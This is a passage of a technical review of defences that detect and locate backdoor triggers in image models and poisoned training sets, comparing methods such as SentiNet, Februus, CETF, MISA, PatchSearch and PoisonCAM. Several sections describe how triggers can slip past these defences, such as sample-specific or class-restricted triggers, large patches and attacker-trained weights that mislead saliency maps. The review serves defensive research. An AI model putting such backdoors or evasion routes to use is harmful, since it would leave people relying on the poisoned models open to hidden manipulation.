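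Random pixels are also a weak baseline. They are scattered over the image, so after three halvings a region of 128 pixels would contain, on average, two of the 16 pixels of a 4x4 trigger. Compact regions would make a better comparison. Sixteen 8x8 squares tile a 32x32 image, and a 4x4 trigger in the corner lies entirely inside one of them. Scanning all sixteen with a large budget would take more runs, but it would cover the trigger without gradient ranking. The ablation includes neither this comparison nor a scan that perturbs the whole image at every stage.

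The experiment also covers only one architecture and one dataset. The paper does not compare guided and random selection on Tiny-ImageNet, where the regions are larger and A2P had the most trouble with patches.

### Budgets and fixed regions

Another test, on 40 patch-backdoored and 40 clean ResNet-18s, compared A2P's budget schedule with alternatives, including one that raised the budget by 2/255 at a time and one that raised it exponentially. A2P's schedule detected the most backdoors and also did better on the clean networks. The budget schedule therefore matters as well as the choice of region, but the experiments varied the two separately, so they don't show which contributes more.

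The two versions of the paper use different fixed squares in the bottom right corner. The 8x8 square in the first version unexpectedly activated the blended backdoors as well as the patch backdoors. The A2P paper describes a 2x2 square instead. With this smaller square, the patch backdoors again responded to larger budgets, but the blended backdoors were difficult to activate. This fits the idea that a region should resemble the trigger in size and strength. It also suggests that a candidate region can reveal a patch even if it covers only a few of the patch's pixels.

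### Larger, clearer and multiple triggers

The researchers trained 24 backdoored ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for each trigger size, using white squares from 2x2 to 14x14 pixels. A2P detected at least 15 of the 24 models (62.5%) at every size, even though the largest square covers 19% of the image. Neural Cleanse performed much worse on squares larger than 12x12, while DF-TND's performance stayed fairly stable but below A2P's.

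They repeated the test for blended triggers with transparencies from 0.7 to 0.95. A2P's lowest rate was 66.7%, well below the 98.3% it reached on CIFAR-10 in the main comparison, which included only transparencies of 0.9 and 0.95. A2P was therefore probably weakest on more visible triggers. If a transparency of 0.95 gives the pattern a weight of 0.05, the trigger changes a pixel by at most 13/255, close to the perturbation sizes A2P allows early on. At 0.7, the change can reach 77/255. By the time A2P allows perturbations that strong, it may have discarded most of the image.

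A2P also caught at least 97.5% of the backdoors when the researchers put triggers in the four corners of the same image. It still caught at least 90% with five test images per class instead of 40.

The tests do not include triggers that work only on images from certain classes. In the FreeEagle experiments, restricting a CIFAR-10 patch backdoor to such images cut Neural Cleanse's detection rate from 90% to 7%. A2P would probably miss more of these backdoors too, because it averages the model's outputs over images from all classes. If the perturbation moved 40% of the images from one of ten classes to the target class with full confidence and moved no others, the target's average probability would rise by only 4 percentage points.

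### Removing the backdoor with A2P's perturbations

The best indirect evidence that the perturbations act like the trigger comes from an attempt to remove backdoors. The researchers took 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, added A2P's perturbations to a fifth of them, and trained the backdoored networks on this set for one epoch. If the perturbations activate the backdoor, this training should make the network ignore it. For comparison, the researchers repeated the training with other changes to the images and recorded the attack success rate each time.

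| Training images | Patch backdoor | Blended backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 99.5% | 100% |
| Clean images only | 99.6% | 100% |
| With the real trigger | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| With random noise | 97.7% | 35.6% |
| With A2P's perturbations | 2.0% | 0.7% |

A2P's perturbations worked almost as well as the real triggers and reduced clean accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. Random noise left the patch backdoor nearly intact, so the content of the perturbation matters. But the comparison doesn't include adversarial perturbations made without region selection. If training on those also weakened the backdoor, as it might, the result would be little evidence that the guidance helps.

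### Independent tests

No independent replication of A2P appears to exist, so all its detection rates come from networks that its own authors trained. Later comparisons have left it out. *Model X-ray* (2024) compares its detector with Neural Cleanse, MNTD and MM-BD, and *DeBackdoor* (2025) includes Neural Cleanse, DF-TND and FreeEagle among its baselines.

The underlying link between adversarial perturbations and backdoors has attracted more interest. *Attack To Defend* (2024) detects backdoored models by their greater sensitivity to adversarial perturbations, and *ABDP* (Yuan, Zhu and colleagues) uses untargeted perturbations to identify the target class.

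## How is a trigger located in a suspicious image?

Unlike the clean images a model scanner works with, a suspicious image may already contain the trigger, so the defender doesn't have to reconstruct it. The defender can cut out a candidate region, paste it onto clean images and check whether the model gives those images the suspicious image's label.

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) builds a defence around this paste test. It checks each incoming image for any pattern that sits in one part of the image and works on almost every image. Besides patch triggers, this includes adversarial patches, which are stickers that an attacker optimises to fool a normal model.

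### How SentiNet proposes regions

1. The model classifies the picture. Call the predicted class $y$.
2. A segmentation algorithm called selective search splits the picture into pieces along its edges and textures. The model classifies each piece, and SentiNet keeps the $k$ most confident classes other than $y$. On ImageNet, whose pictures contain about 1.5 classes each, $k$ is 2.
3. SentiNet makes a Grad-CAM map for $y$ and keeps every location whose value exceeds 15% of the map's maximum. This is the main mask.
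4. It makes a mask in the same way for each of the $k$ other classes and subtracts it from the main mask.
5. The main mask and the remainders from step 4 are the candidate regions.

The subtraction matters because a 15% cut-off leaves much of the image in the mask. In one of the paper's examples, from a face-recognition network, the mask for the target class covers both the trigger and the person's face. A mask for another class covers the face but not the trigger, so subtracting it leaves mostly trigger. Suppose the target-class mask has 40 cells, 9 on the trigger and 31 on the face, and the other mask covers 28 of the face cells. Subtraction leaves 12 cells and raises the trigger's share from 23% to 75%. If a subtraction removes part of the trigger, the full target-class mask is still among the candidates.

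### The paste test and its control

SentiNet pastes each region $R$ onto $n$ clean images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and computes two numbers:

$$\text{fooled}(R) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i \text{ with } R) = y\big] \qquad\quad \text{conf}(R) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c\,(x_i \text{ with noise in place of } R)$$

SentiNet's first measure is the share of images that take on the suspicious image's label. The second is the model's average confidence $c$ in its predictions when the region's outline is filled with an inert pattern, such as random noise. This serves as a control because a large region can change a prediction just by covering the original object. The noise would cover the object too, so the confidence would drop.

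In this invented example, someone has stuck a football club's badge on a stop sign. The model labels a photograph of the sign "stop", and the Grad-CAM map highlights the badge, as these maps often do with conspicuous objects. The table compares the badge with two other regions.

| Region | Share of the image | Clean images that become "$y$" | Confidence with noise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
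| Badge on a stop sign, $y$ = stop | 4% | 3 of 100 | 0.93 | Harmless |
| Whole face of a stop sign, $y$ = stop | 60% | 88 of 100 | 0.35 | Harmless |
| Yellow note on a stop sign, $y$ = speed limit | 4% | 96 of 100 | 0.93 | Trigger |

Pasting the badge onto other pictures changes almost no predictions, so the paste test rules it out as a trigger even though the map highlighted it. Pasting the face of the stop sign makes the model classify most of the other pictures as stop signs, so the count of changed predictions alone would produce a false alarm. The control prevents this because noise of the same size also lowers the model's confidence. Only the yellow note combines a high count with high confidence.

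To set the boundary between harmless and malicious regions, SentiNet computes both numbers for clean pictures, plots each pair as a point, and fits a curve along the outer edge of the points. It then flags a new picture if its point lies too far outside the curve. The defender needs no examples of attacks because the curve is fitted only to clean pictures.

### What the 96% average contains

Chou and colleagues report an average true positive rate (the share of attacks detected) of 96.22% and an average true negative rate (the share of clean pictures passed) of 95.36%. These are the means of five tests:

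| Model | Attack | True positives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 for faces, backdoored | Trigger, with noise as the inert pattern | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| VGG-16 for faces, backdoored | Trigger, with a checkerboard as the inert pattern | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Faster-RCNN for road signs, backdoored | Yellow flower | 85.0% | 86.9% |
| VGG-16 for ImageNet, normal | One adversarial patch | 98.5% | 95.3% |
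| VGG-16 for ImageNet, normal | Two adversarial patches | 99.2% | 95.3% |

Only the first three rows involve a backdoor, and two of those use the same network. Counting each backdoored network once, with noise as the inert pattern, gives averages of 92% and 93%. Two networks are a small sample, and their results differ a lot. On the road signs, SentiNet caught 114 of the 134 pictures that fooled the model and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean ones. Chou and colleagues attribute these errors to the coarse Grad-CAM maps, since the relevant layer has a grid of only 12x12 cells. A coarse mask includes pixels around the flower, which makes the result of the paste test less clear.

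Chou and colleagues also printed an adversarial patch and filmed it next to a banana. SentiNet detected the patch in 93.7% of the frames and passed 90.2% of the frames without it. A check takes about 2.5 seconds, and segmentation takes up three quarters of that time. They consider this speed acceptable for face recognition but possibly too slow for driving.

### Februus: removing the region and repainting it

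*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) uses the map to repair the image without deciding whether it carries a trigger. It makes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class, scales it from 0 to 1, and replaces the area where the map exceeds a threshold with a plain grey box. A generative network, trained on unlabelled clean images with random holes, then repaints the box, and the classifier labels the repaired image.

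Februus repaints the removed region to protect accuracy, because clean images lose their most informative part too. Without repainting, the removal can reduce the model's performance by up to 10%. Doan and colleagues set the threshold so that Februus removes and repaints the largest region it can while keeping the loss of accuracy on the defender's own test images below 2%. The resulting thresholds were 0.7 for CIFAR-10 and a set of faces, 0.8 for the German traffic signs and 0.5 for the Belgian ones.

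| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.25% | 90.79% | 90.18% |
| German signs | 100% | 0.00% | 96.78% | 95.13% |
| Belgian signs | 100% | 0.12% | 97.04% | 95.60% |
| Faces | 100% | 0.00% | 91.86% | 91.79% |

The triggers were realistic objects such as a flower, a yellow note, a flag on a shirt and a facial tattoo. The flower was fairly small, covering 6% of each CIFAR-10 image and 2% of each Belgian sign.

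Februus did less well in later tests by a rival group. In *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) ran it on a VGG-16 face network with a relatively large square trigger, and 92.83% of the attacks still succeeded. They explain that Grad-CAM highlighted only part of the square, and the part Februus left in place was enough to activate the backdoor. With two triggers in one picture, 28.5% of the attacks succeeded, and with three, 50.9% did.

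They also found that Februus reduced clean accuracy by 6 to 23 percentage points, far more than Doan and colleagues would have accepted when setting the threshold. The rival group may have used different thresholds or a weaker repainting network. But tuning Februus to protect accuracy wouldn't have helped against the large square, because it would have removed less of each picture and left even more of the trigger.

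### CETF: searching inside an enlarged box

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a map should only give a rough starting point. Their CAM-focused evolutionary filter (CETF) keeps the parts of the Grad-CAM map above 0.7, draws the smallest rectangle around them and enlarges it. It then looks for the trigger inside this box with differential evolution, a search method that maintains a population of solutions and combines them to get better ones. The population consists of 40 rectangles, and the search runs for at most 100 generations. CETF scores each rectangle $u$ with

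$$\text{fitness}(u) = 1000 \cdot \text{flag}(u) + 1000 \cdot \text{flips}(u) - \frac{s(u)^2}{S}$$

Here flag is 1 if painting over the rectangle with the picture's average colour changes the prediction, and 0 otherwise. At every step of the search, CETF also pastes the rectangle onto ten clean images, and flips is the share of them that take on the picture's label. The rectangle has area $s$, and the whole picture has area $S$.

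One of their triggers was a round British flag, 40 pixels across, on faces of 160x160 pixels. With invented values for flag and flips, the scores might be:

| Rectangle | flag | flips | $s^2/S$ | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40x40, around the whole flag | 1 | 1.0 | 100 | 1,900 |
| 20x20, inside the flag | 0 | 0.3 | 6 | 294 |
| 80x80, flag and part of the face | 1 | 1.0 | 1,600 | 400 |
| 100x100, from a clean face | 1 | 0.2 | 3,906 | −2,706 |

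The rectangle around the whole flag scores highest. On a clean picture, the best score may be negative, in which case CETF accepts the picture without further testing. Otherwise, it pastes the best rectangle onto a larger set of clean images and reports a trigger if more than half of them change to the picture's label.

The size penalty is much weaker on small images. A rectangle covering half the image loses 6,400 points at 160x160 pixels, but only 256 at 32x32. On small images of traffic signs, the search may therefore return a large piece of a clean sign, which the final paste test then has to rule out as a trigger.

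| Trigger | Attack success after Februus | Attack success after CETF |
|---|---|---|
| 2x2 yellow block on traffic signs | 0.49% | 0% |
| Large square on faces | 92.83% | 0% |
| One flag on faces | 3.48% | 0.72% |
| Two flags | 28.50% | 0% |
| Three flags | 50.90% | 0% |
| Flag of random size | 20.80% | 0.38% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on all three networks, so CETF can't have rejected many clean pictures. Zhou and colleagues tested detection only on patches.

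This precision takes a lot of computation. Scoring one rectangle takes 11 runs of the model, one with the rectangle painted over and ten with it pasted onto clean images. A full search would need about 44,000 runs, although the search illustrated in the paper finished after 11 generations, or roughly 5,000 runs. With a population of ten rectangles instead of 40, 15.49% of the attacks on the traffic-sign network got through. Zhou and colleagues say that CETF uses Grad-CAM only to save time and could work without it, but their experiments don't include a search without the map.

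### MISA: looking for abnormal attributions

*MISA* first checks whether the map as a whole looks unusual. It makes its maps with DeepSHAP, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction compared with a baseline image, such as a black one. It trains a one-class support vector machine (SVM) on the maps of clean images to learn what normal maps look like. If the SVM flags a new image's map as abnormal, MISA selects the pixels whose map values are more than two standard deviations above the mean. It then inserts these pixels into 100 clean images and reports a trigger if the classifier gives at least half of them the new image's label.

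If MISA detects nothing suspicious at the input layer, it repeats the procedure on the outputs of each later layer. The researchers trained about 400 backdoored networks on four datasets and recorded how many images containing triggers MISA detected.

| Trigger | Input layer only | Intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3x3 patch | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| 8x8 patch | 74.3% | 94.0% |
| Patch in the centre | 68.1% | 89.1% |
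| Scattered pixels | 67.8% | 97.6% |
| Photo filter | 0.3% | 94.0% |
| Smooth pattern | 0.0% | 98.8% |

Using the later layers finds triggers that the pixel map misses, but it also raises the false alarm rate on networks without a backdoor from 2.8% to 14.7%. A detection at a later layer is also less useful for locating the trigger because it identifies internal features instead of pixels.

MISA's experiments also measure how much the paste test contributes. The SVM alone flagged about 70% of clean pictures on every dataset, because it was set to treat up to 70% of the clean maps as outliers so that it would miss few triggers. With the paste test, false alarms fell to 0.5% on handwritten digits, 15.0% on CIFAR-10, 18.8% on traffic signs and 27.1% on pictures of clothing. The share of triggers detected fell by less than two percentage points, except on the digits, where it went from 98.8%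 to 91.2%. The remaining false alarms are too many for a busy system. MISA has no control with an inert pattern, which may partly explain them.

A version of MISA that used Grad-CAM instead of DeepSHAP and had no SVM detected 70.7% of the triggers on one traffic-sign network with a square trigger, compared with 100% for the full method.

### How the threshold sets the size of the region

The four methods threshold their maps at very different levels. If the map for a 224x224 image falls linearly from 1 at the centre of a 40x40 trigger to 0 at a distance of 50 pixels, each threshold selects a disc around the centre.

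| Threshold | Used by | Radius in pixels | Area in pixels | Share of trigger covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | SentiNet | 42.5 | 5,670 | 100% |
| 0.36 (mean plus two standard deviations) | MISA | 32 | 3,240 | 100% |
| 0.5 | Februus, Belgian signs | 25 | 1,960 | 97% |
| 0.7 | Februus, CIFAR-10 and faces; CETF before enlarging | 15 | 710 | 44% |
| 0.8 | Februus, German signs | 10 | 310 | 20% |

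SentiNet's region is 18 times as large as the region at a threshold of 0.8. It covers the whole trigger and a lot of background, which the subtraction is meant to remove. CETF starts with less than half of the trigger but can recover the rest because it enlarges the box before searching. Februus has no such correction, and lowering its threshold would require the repainting network to fill in more of the image.

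MISA's threshold adapts to each map, but the region it selects can cover at most a fifth of the map. By Cantelli's inequality, no more than a fifth of any set of numbers can lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. A trigger that fills a quarter of the image therefore can't fit inside MISA's region, however accurate the map is.

The measured overlaps between maps and triggers showed that real Grad-CAM maps are less regular than this disc, so no single threshold suits every network. The threshold matters less if a method tests or refines the region afterwards.

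### Triggers that escape the paste test

The paste test assumes that a trigger works on any image. A sample-specific trigger works only on the image it was made for, so pasting it onto another may have no effect. Chou and colleagues list such triggers, and triggers split into separate pieces, as possible difficulties for SentiNet.

Some backdoors respond only to images from certain classes. Doan and colleagues built one in a face network with 170 people, with a trigger meant to work on 50 of them. It succeeded on 97.95% of pictures of those 50 people and on at most 17.7% of the others. If a defender cut out this trigger perfectly and pasted it onto pictures spread evenly over all 170 people, at most 41% would change to the target class. CETF and MISA both require about half of the pictures to change, so they would pass the original picture as clean. Februus doesn't depend on a paste test,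 and it reduced the attack's success on the 50 people to 15.24%.

Large patches cause a different problem because they can escape detection. In SentiNet's tests, the confidence under noise fell as the patch grew. A partly transparent patch covering more than roughly 35% of the image fell below the detection boundary but still fooled the model 90% of the time.

### An attacker confined to a patch

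Chou and colleagues also tested whether an attacker who knows exactly how SentiNet works, but can change only the pixels of a patch, could manipulate the Grad-CAM map.

The researchers could produce whatever map they wanted by adding noise to the whole picture, but not when the noise was confined to one area. When they tried to make the map highlight the bottom right corner by changing pixels in the top left, the highlight stayed near the changed pixels.

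Chou and colleagues then tried to hide the patch by lowering its saliency, meaning the strength of the Grad-CAM map over it. The patch became less able to fool the model as its saliency fell. They looked for the best compromise by optimising patches for both goals together and varying the weight on each. For every weighting, they made 40 patches and put each on 100 images. They counted a patch as hidden if the map overlapped with less than half of it. At the best weighting, an average of only 10% of the attempts both fooled the model and hid the patch. They conclude that an attacker gains very little by attacking Grad-CAM.

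The experiments support this conclusion only for the model they used. The shorter workshop version of *SentiNet* states that this was an uncompromised VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. A patch could fool that network only through features it had learned from ordinary photographs. Grad-CAM builds its map from the same features, so it is unsurprising that the patch's ability to fool the network and its prominence on the map fell together. The main results do include backdoored networks, but nobody had designed those backdoors to evade SentiNet, so they don't show whether the conclusion extends to backdoored models.

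An attacker who trained the model chose its weights as well as the trigger. These tests don't limit how the weights can affect the map, so the map can be misleading. *MISA* expects that trying to disguise its maps would make the backdoor less reliable, but leaves a full investigation to future work.

Chou and colleagues consider an attacker who trains the model to assign the inert pattern to the target class, which would stop the control from distinguishing a trigger from noise. They answer that the defender can pick the pattern after receiving the model and check how the model responds to it. Noise and a checkerboard gave almost the same results on the face network, so the defender has some choice of pattern.

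### What the defences of 2025 and 2026 changed

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes how defences have moved from purely spatial methods to detecting anomalies in a model's internal representations and cleaning the input. Most recent defences that still locate the trigger do so by changing parts of the image and observing the output rather than by using Grad-CAM, so many of them work without the model's weights.

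Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, use a segmentation of the picture instead of an attention map. Their defence, TRIM, splits the picture into regions with the Segment Anything Model, a general segmentation network. It discards large regions, which are probably the main object or the background, and repaints each of the others in turn. If repainting a region changes the prediction, TRIM marks it as suspicious, and at the end it repaints all the marked regions together. It also stores a description of each tested region so that it can recognise the same trigger in later pictures without new queries. The best reported results are an attack success rate of 1.16% and clean accuracy of 87.87%, but typical results may be worse.

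TRIM has no paste test, so it could mistake a small harmless object for a trigger if repainting the object changes the label. It could also miss both triggers in a picture if either is enough to activate the backdoor, because repainting one leaves the other working and the prediction stays the same. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge a milder case, in which a dominant trigger hides a weaker one until TRIM has stored the dominant one.

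An object detector returns many boxes and labels, so it has no single predicted class to explain, and a trigger can make it miss an object entirely. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) slides a small clean object across the picture and records how confidently the detector recognises it at each position. In the illustrated example, confidence was high at the edges and dropped sharply near a trigger in the centre, but detection returned to normal when the object completely covered the trigger. The defender can therefore map the trigger's influence using only the detector's outputs.

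A pretrained vision encoder outputs an embedding (a list of numbers) instead of a class, so Grad-CAM for a predicted class and the usual paste test can't be used. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) masks more and more of the picture and tracks how the embedding changes. If the picture contains a trigger, the trigger almost entirely determines the embedding, so the embedding barely changes while the masks cover other areas, then jumps when a mask disables the trigger. In a clean picture, many features contribute to the embedding. The method uses the jump to detect the trigger, but the area masked just before the jump would also be a natural candidate region. *DetectViT* (2026) also flags individual pictures, using differences between a transformer's attention heads.

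Systems that have to act on what they see may not be able to discard a suspicious picture. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) applies the Februus approach to robots. It masks the image patches identified as carrying the trigger, regenerates them from the rest of the scene and passes the repaired picture to the robot's controller. Its decoder is trained on images with 5% to 25% of the patches missing. In agents that operate a computer screen, some triggers are harder to locate reliably than others. When the trigger was typed text, the centre of the region proposed by *IDEA* fell inside the text in only 49.4% of the correct alarms, far less often than for pop-up or patch triggers.

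## How are triggers located in a poisoned training set?

A defender who has a backdoored model's training data already has images of the trigger, often hundreds of them. In the main experiments below, about 650 of the 127,000 training images carry the same patch. The defender doesn't know which ones, but the attention map only has to locate the patch in a few of them, because a copy of the trigger makes the other poisoned images much easier to recognise. A defender with only one suspicious image needs the map to work on that image.

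Many defences filter training data without locating the trigger. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes filtering as a dominant defence before training, and filtering often means removing images whose internal representations look anomalous. Locating the trigger takes more work, but it gives the defender a pattern to search for and evidence that a person can check.

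### Training without labels

In self-supervised learning, a network trains on images without class labels, for example by learning to match two altered versions of the same picture. It outputs a representation of each image, called an embedding, instead of a class. Someone with a small labelled dataset can then train a simple classifier on these embeddings.

Because the training images have no labels to change, an attacker pastes the trigger onto pictures of the target class, say rottweilers, and the network learns to associate the trigger with that class. A classifier trained on top of the network then tends to label any picture with the trigger as a rottweiler.

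Since Grad-CAM has no class score to work with here, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, use a score for membership of a cluster instead. If $f(x)$ is the representation of image $x$ and $\mu_c$ the centre of cluster $c$, the score is their cosine similarity:

$$y^c(x) = \frac{f(x)\cdot \mu_c}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert \mu_c\rVert}$$

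Poisoned images tend to lie close together in representation space. If the trigger causes this clustering, the attention map for the cluster should highlight the trigger.

### PatchSearch, step by step

Their method, PatchSearch, works as follows:

1. Train a network on the poisoned data and sort all the images into 1,000 clusters with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest cluster centre.
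2. Pick two random images from each cluster and make a Grad-CAM map of each for its own cluster.
3. Cut out the 60x60 window with the highest map values. This is the candidate region.
4. Paste it onto 1,000 test images and count how many move into the candidate's cluster. This count is the poison score.
5. Give each cluster the highest score among its images, discard the lowest-scoring quarter of the clusters, and return to step 2 until no clusters are left.
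6. Paste the 20 highest-scoring patches onto training images and train a small network, the poison classifier, to distinguish the results from untouched images. Remove every training image that it flags.
7. Train the final model on the remaining images.

Step 4 is SentiNet's paste test, except that it checks an image's cluster instead of its class. The test images come from near the cluster centres, so they are hard to move to another cluster, and they don't all have to be clean.

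Steps 2 to 5 save time by scoring only about 8,000 images, or 6% of the training set. The first round scores 2,000, the next 1,500, and so on. If 0.5% of the training set is poisoned, a random 8,000 images would include about 41 poisoned ones. In the tests with that poison rate and the vision transformer ViT-B, an average of 73.5 of the 100 highest-ranked images were poisoned, so discarding clusters directed the search towards poisoned images.

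The poison classifier's "untouched" training examples include the poisoned images it is supposed to find, an error the defender can't fully avoid. Tejankar and colleagues therefore leave out the 10% of images with the highest poison scores and stop training early.

The defender also has to choose the window size without knowing the size of the trigger. Tejankar and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and keeping the one with the highest ratio of the poison scores' standard deviation to their mean. With a badly chosen window, all the scores look alike. Suppose a huge window gives scores of 900, 920, 940 and 950 because it covers most of every test image. The ratio is 0.02. If a smaller window gives 5, 6, 8 and 850, the ratio is 1.7, and the last image probably contains a trigger. In their tests, the defense found the most poisoned images at the size with the highest ratio.

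With ViT-B, the whole search took 1.5 hours on four graphics processors, compared with about 16 hours for training the network.

### Replacing the gradient with masks

*Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps this pipeline but makes the map without gradients. Its method, PoisonCAM, blacks out a square window at 256 random positions, one at a time, and records which cluster the network assigns to each masked copy. Covering the trigger should move a poisoned image out of the trigger's cluster.

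Each mask $m_j$ is 1 inside its window and 0 elsewhere. Its score $a_j$ is 1 if the masked copy lands in a different cluster from most of the copies. Otherwise, the score is the copy's distance from its cluster centre, rescaled so that the distances for all the masks run from 0 to 1. The map averages, at each pixel, the scores of the masks that covered it:

$$A = \frac{\sum_j a_j\, m_j}{\sum_j m_j}$$

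For example, if an image is divided into 3x3 cells, with the trigger in the top right cell, a window of 2x2 cells has four possible positions.

| Window | Cluster | Distance from centre | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | Unchanged | 0.29 | 0.3 |
| Top right | Changed | 0.50 | 1 |
| Bottom left | Unchanged | 0.20 | 0 |
| Bottom right | Unchanged | 0.26 | 0.2 |

All four windows cover the central cell, so its value is (0.3 + 1 + 0 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.375. Only the top right window covers the trigger's cell, which gets a 1. The full map is

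$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.65 & 1 \\ 0.15 & 0.375 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

PoisonCAM then selects the window with the largest sum as the candidate region. This is the top right window, with a sum of 2.625, compared with 1.475 for the next largest.

The distances matter more than this example suggests. A 60x60 window has 27,225 possible positions in a 224x224 image, and only 121 of them cover a 50x50 trigger completely. With 256 random masks, about one per image will cover the whole trigger. Most of the evidence must therefore come from masks that hide part of the trigger, and these may only push the image away from its cluster centre.

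A clean image has a hottest window too, perhaps over a dog's head, so PoisonCAM still needs the paste test.

Making the map takes 256 runs of the network, while Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass. Qian and colleagues report the time per image only as a curve that rises with the number of masks. But the paste test takes 1,000 runs per image in both methods, so the masks should increase the computation by only about a quarter.

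### The comparison on ImageNet-100

Both groups trained ViT-B on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using the self-supervised method MoCo-v3. They poisoned either half or all of the images of one class (poison rates of 0.5% and 1.0%) and repeated this for ten target classes, including rottweiler, ambulance, laptop and pirate ship. The triggers were 50x50-pixel patches at random positions away from the edges.

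Qian and colleagues report that, with rottweiler as the target and a 0.5% poison rate, 10% of PatchSearch's top 20 patches and 3% of its top 100 were triggers, compared with 95% and 96% for PoisonCAM. In their appendix, they separately define a correct patch as one that contains any part of the trigger.

The PoisonCAM paper also reports IoU and coverage (called the catch rate). For rottweiler, PoisonCAM's catch rate was close to 100% for the top 20 to top 100 patches. With two or three backdoors planted at once, PoisonCAM had a higher catch rate than PatchSearch at every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 500. The IoU values appear only in charts. They can't exceed 0.69, because a 60x60 window that contains the whole trigger has an IoU of 2,500 / 3,600.

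However, PatchSearch did far better in its own paper. The next table gives averages over the ten target classes at a 0.5% poison rate. Recall is the share of poisoned images that the method removed, and precision is the share of removed images that were poisoned.

| | PatchSearch, original paper | PatchSearch, rerun by Qian and colleagues | PoisonCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images removed | 1,567 | 12,808 | 1,571 |
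| Recall | 98.8% | 84.4% | 98.7% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 5.4% | 49.3% |
| Attack success, no defence | 34.5% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Attack success, retrained model | 0.8% | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| Clean accuracy, no defence | 70.6% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| Clean accuracy, retrained model | 70.2% | 66.9% | 69.7% |

PoisonCAM was much more precise than the rerun of PatchSearch, but only slightly more precise than PatchSearch as first published. At a 1.0% poison rate, its precision was 64.3%, compared with 20.9% in the rerun and 59.5% in the original PatchSearch paper. Recall was about 99% in all three.

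For rottweiler, Tejankar and colleagues found that all of PatchSearch's top 20 images were poisoned, but in the rerun by Qian and colleagues, only two of the top 20 patches were triggers. These results can hardly both be typical of PatchSearch. A weak backdoor doesn't explain the difference, since the attack succeeded 63.9% of the time in the rerun's undefended model and about 29% of the time in the original. Qian and colleagues used the official code and gave both methods the same trained networks, but they don't discuss the difference. Something in their networks or set-up may have made the Grad-CAM maps less accurate, and their example maps for PatchSearch do look scattered. In that case, masking would be the more robust choice, but the results don't show that masks generally find triggers much better than Grad-CAM.

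As described, PoisonCAM differs from PatchSearch in its scoring as well as its map. PatchSearch counts only the test images that move into the candidate's own cluster, while PoisonCAM counts any change of cluster. A patch that scatters 600 test images across many clusters would score 600 in PoisonCAM and close to zero in PatchSearch. PoisonCAM also ranks clusters by the sum of their images' scores, while PatchSearch uses the highest score. These differences may be loose wording, since Qian and colleagues say they follow PatchSearch's search strategy. If they are real, some of the difference between the two methods comes from the scoring.

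The best evidence for the map itself comes from an experiment in which Qian and colleagues varied only the masks. Blacking out the whole window gave better IoU, catch rate and precision than blacking out alternate blocks or a random half of the blocks. They ran this test only for rottweiler.

### Where the pipeline fails

An attention map fails when the hottest window in a poisoned image misses the trigger. Neither paper reports how often this happens across all poisoned images. The catch rates cover only the highest-ranked patches, which have already passed the paste test, and a patch without the trigger would rarely pass it. The catch rate can therefore be near 100% even if the maps miss the trigger in many other images.

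Other failures come from the search rather than the attention map. For ambulance, Tejankar and colleagues kept Grad-CAM but varied how many images PatchSearch scored. When it scored 1.8% of the training set, 20% of the top 20 images were poisoned. That share rose to 80% when it scored 6.4% of the set and to 100% when it scored 9.4%. Using only ten test images in the paste test, instead of 1,000, also cut the share from 80% to 5%.

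Some clean patches pass the paste test because they do influence the network. Qian and colleagues found that honeycomb patterns could act as a natural trigger, and that some clean images contained pixels resembling the real trigger. In these cases, the map highlights an influential region that the attacker didn't add.

In PatchSearch's own tests, the poison classifier was responsible for most of the clean images removed by mistake. On ViT-B at a 0.5% poison rate, 96.5% of the top 20 images were poisoned, yet about half of the images the classifier removed were clean. The classifier can also make up for a poor search. In the rottweiler rerun, it learned from 20 patches, only two of which were triggers, and still found 97.1% of the poisoned images, but it also removed about 7,800 clean ones. In PoisonCAM, the classifier missed some images with unusually large or small triggers.

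Removing clean images does less harm than leaving poisoned ones. In the rerun, PatchSearch found at least 70% of the poisoned images for seven of the ten targets. The other three (ambulance, laptop and pirate ship) account for 90% of the remaining attack success, summed over all ten. For laptop, PatchSearch left about 200 poisoned images in the training set, and the attack on the retrained model still succeeded 24.5% of the time. When Tejankar and colleagues ran PatchSearch on a clean dataset, it removed about 5% of the images and accuracy fell only slightly.

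PatchSearch also depends on the network having learned the backdoor well. With a ResNet-18 trained by an older method, MoCo-v2, the attack succeeded only 14.2% of the time, and just 52.5% of the top 20 images were poisoned. Tejankar and colleagues instead searched with ViT-B, which learns the backdoor more easily, and then trained the ResNet-18 on the filtered data, which reduced attack success to 0.8%. A defender who has the training set, rather than only a finished model, can choose which network to search with.

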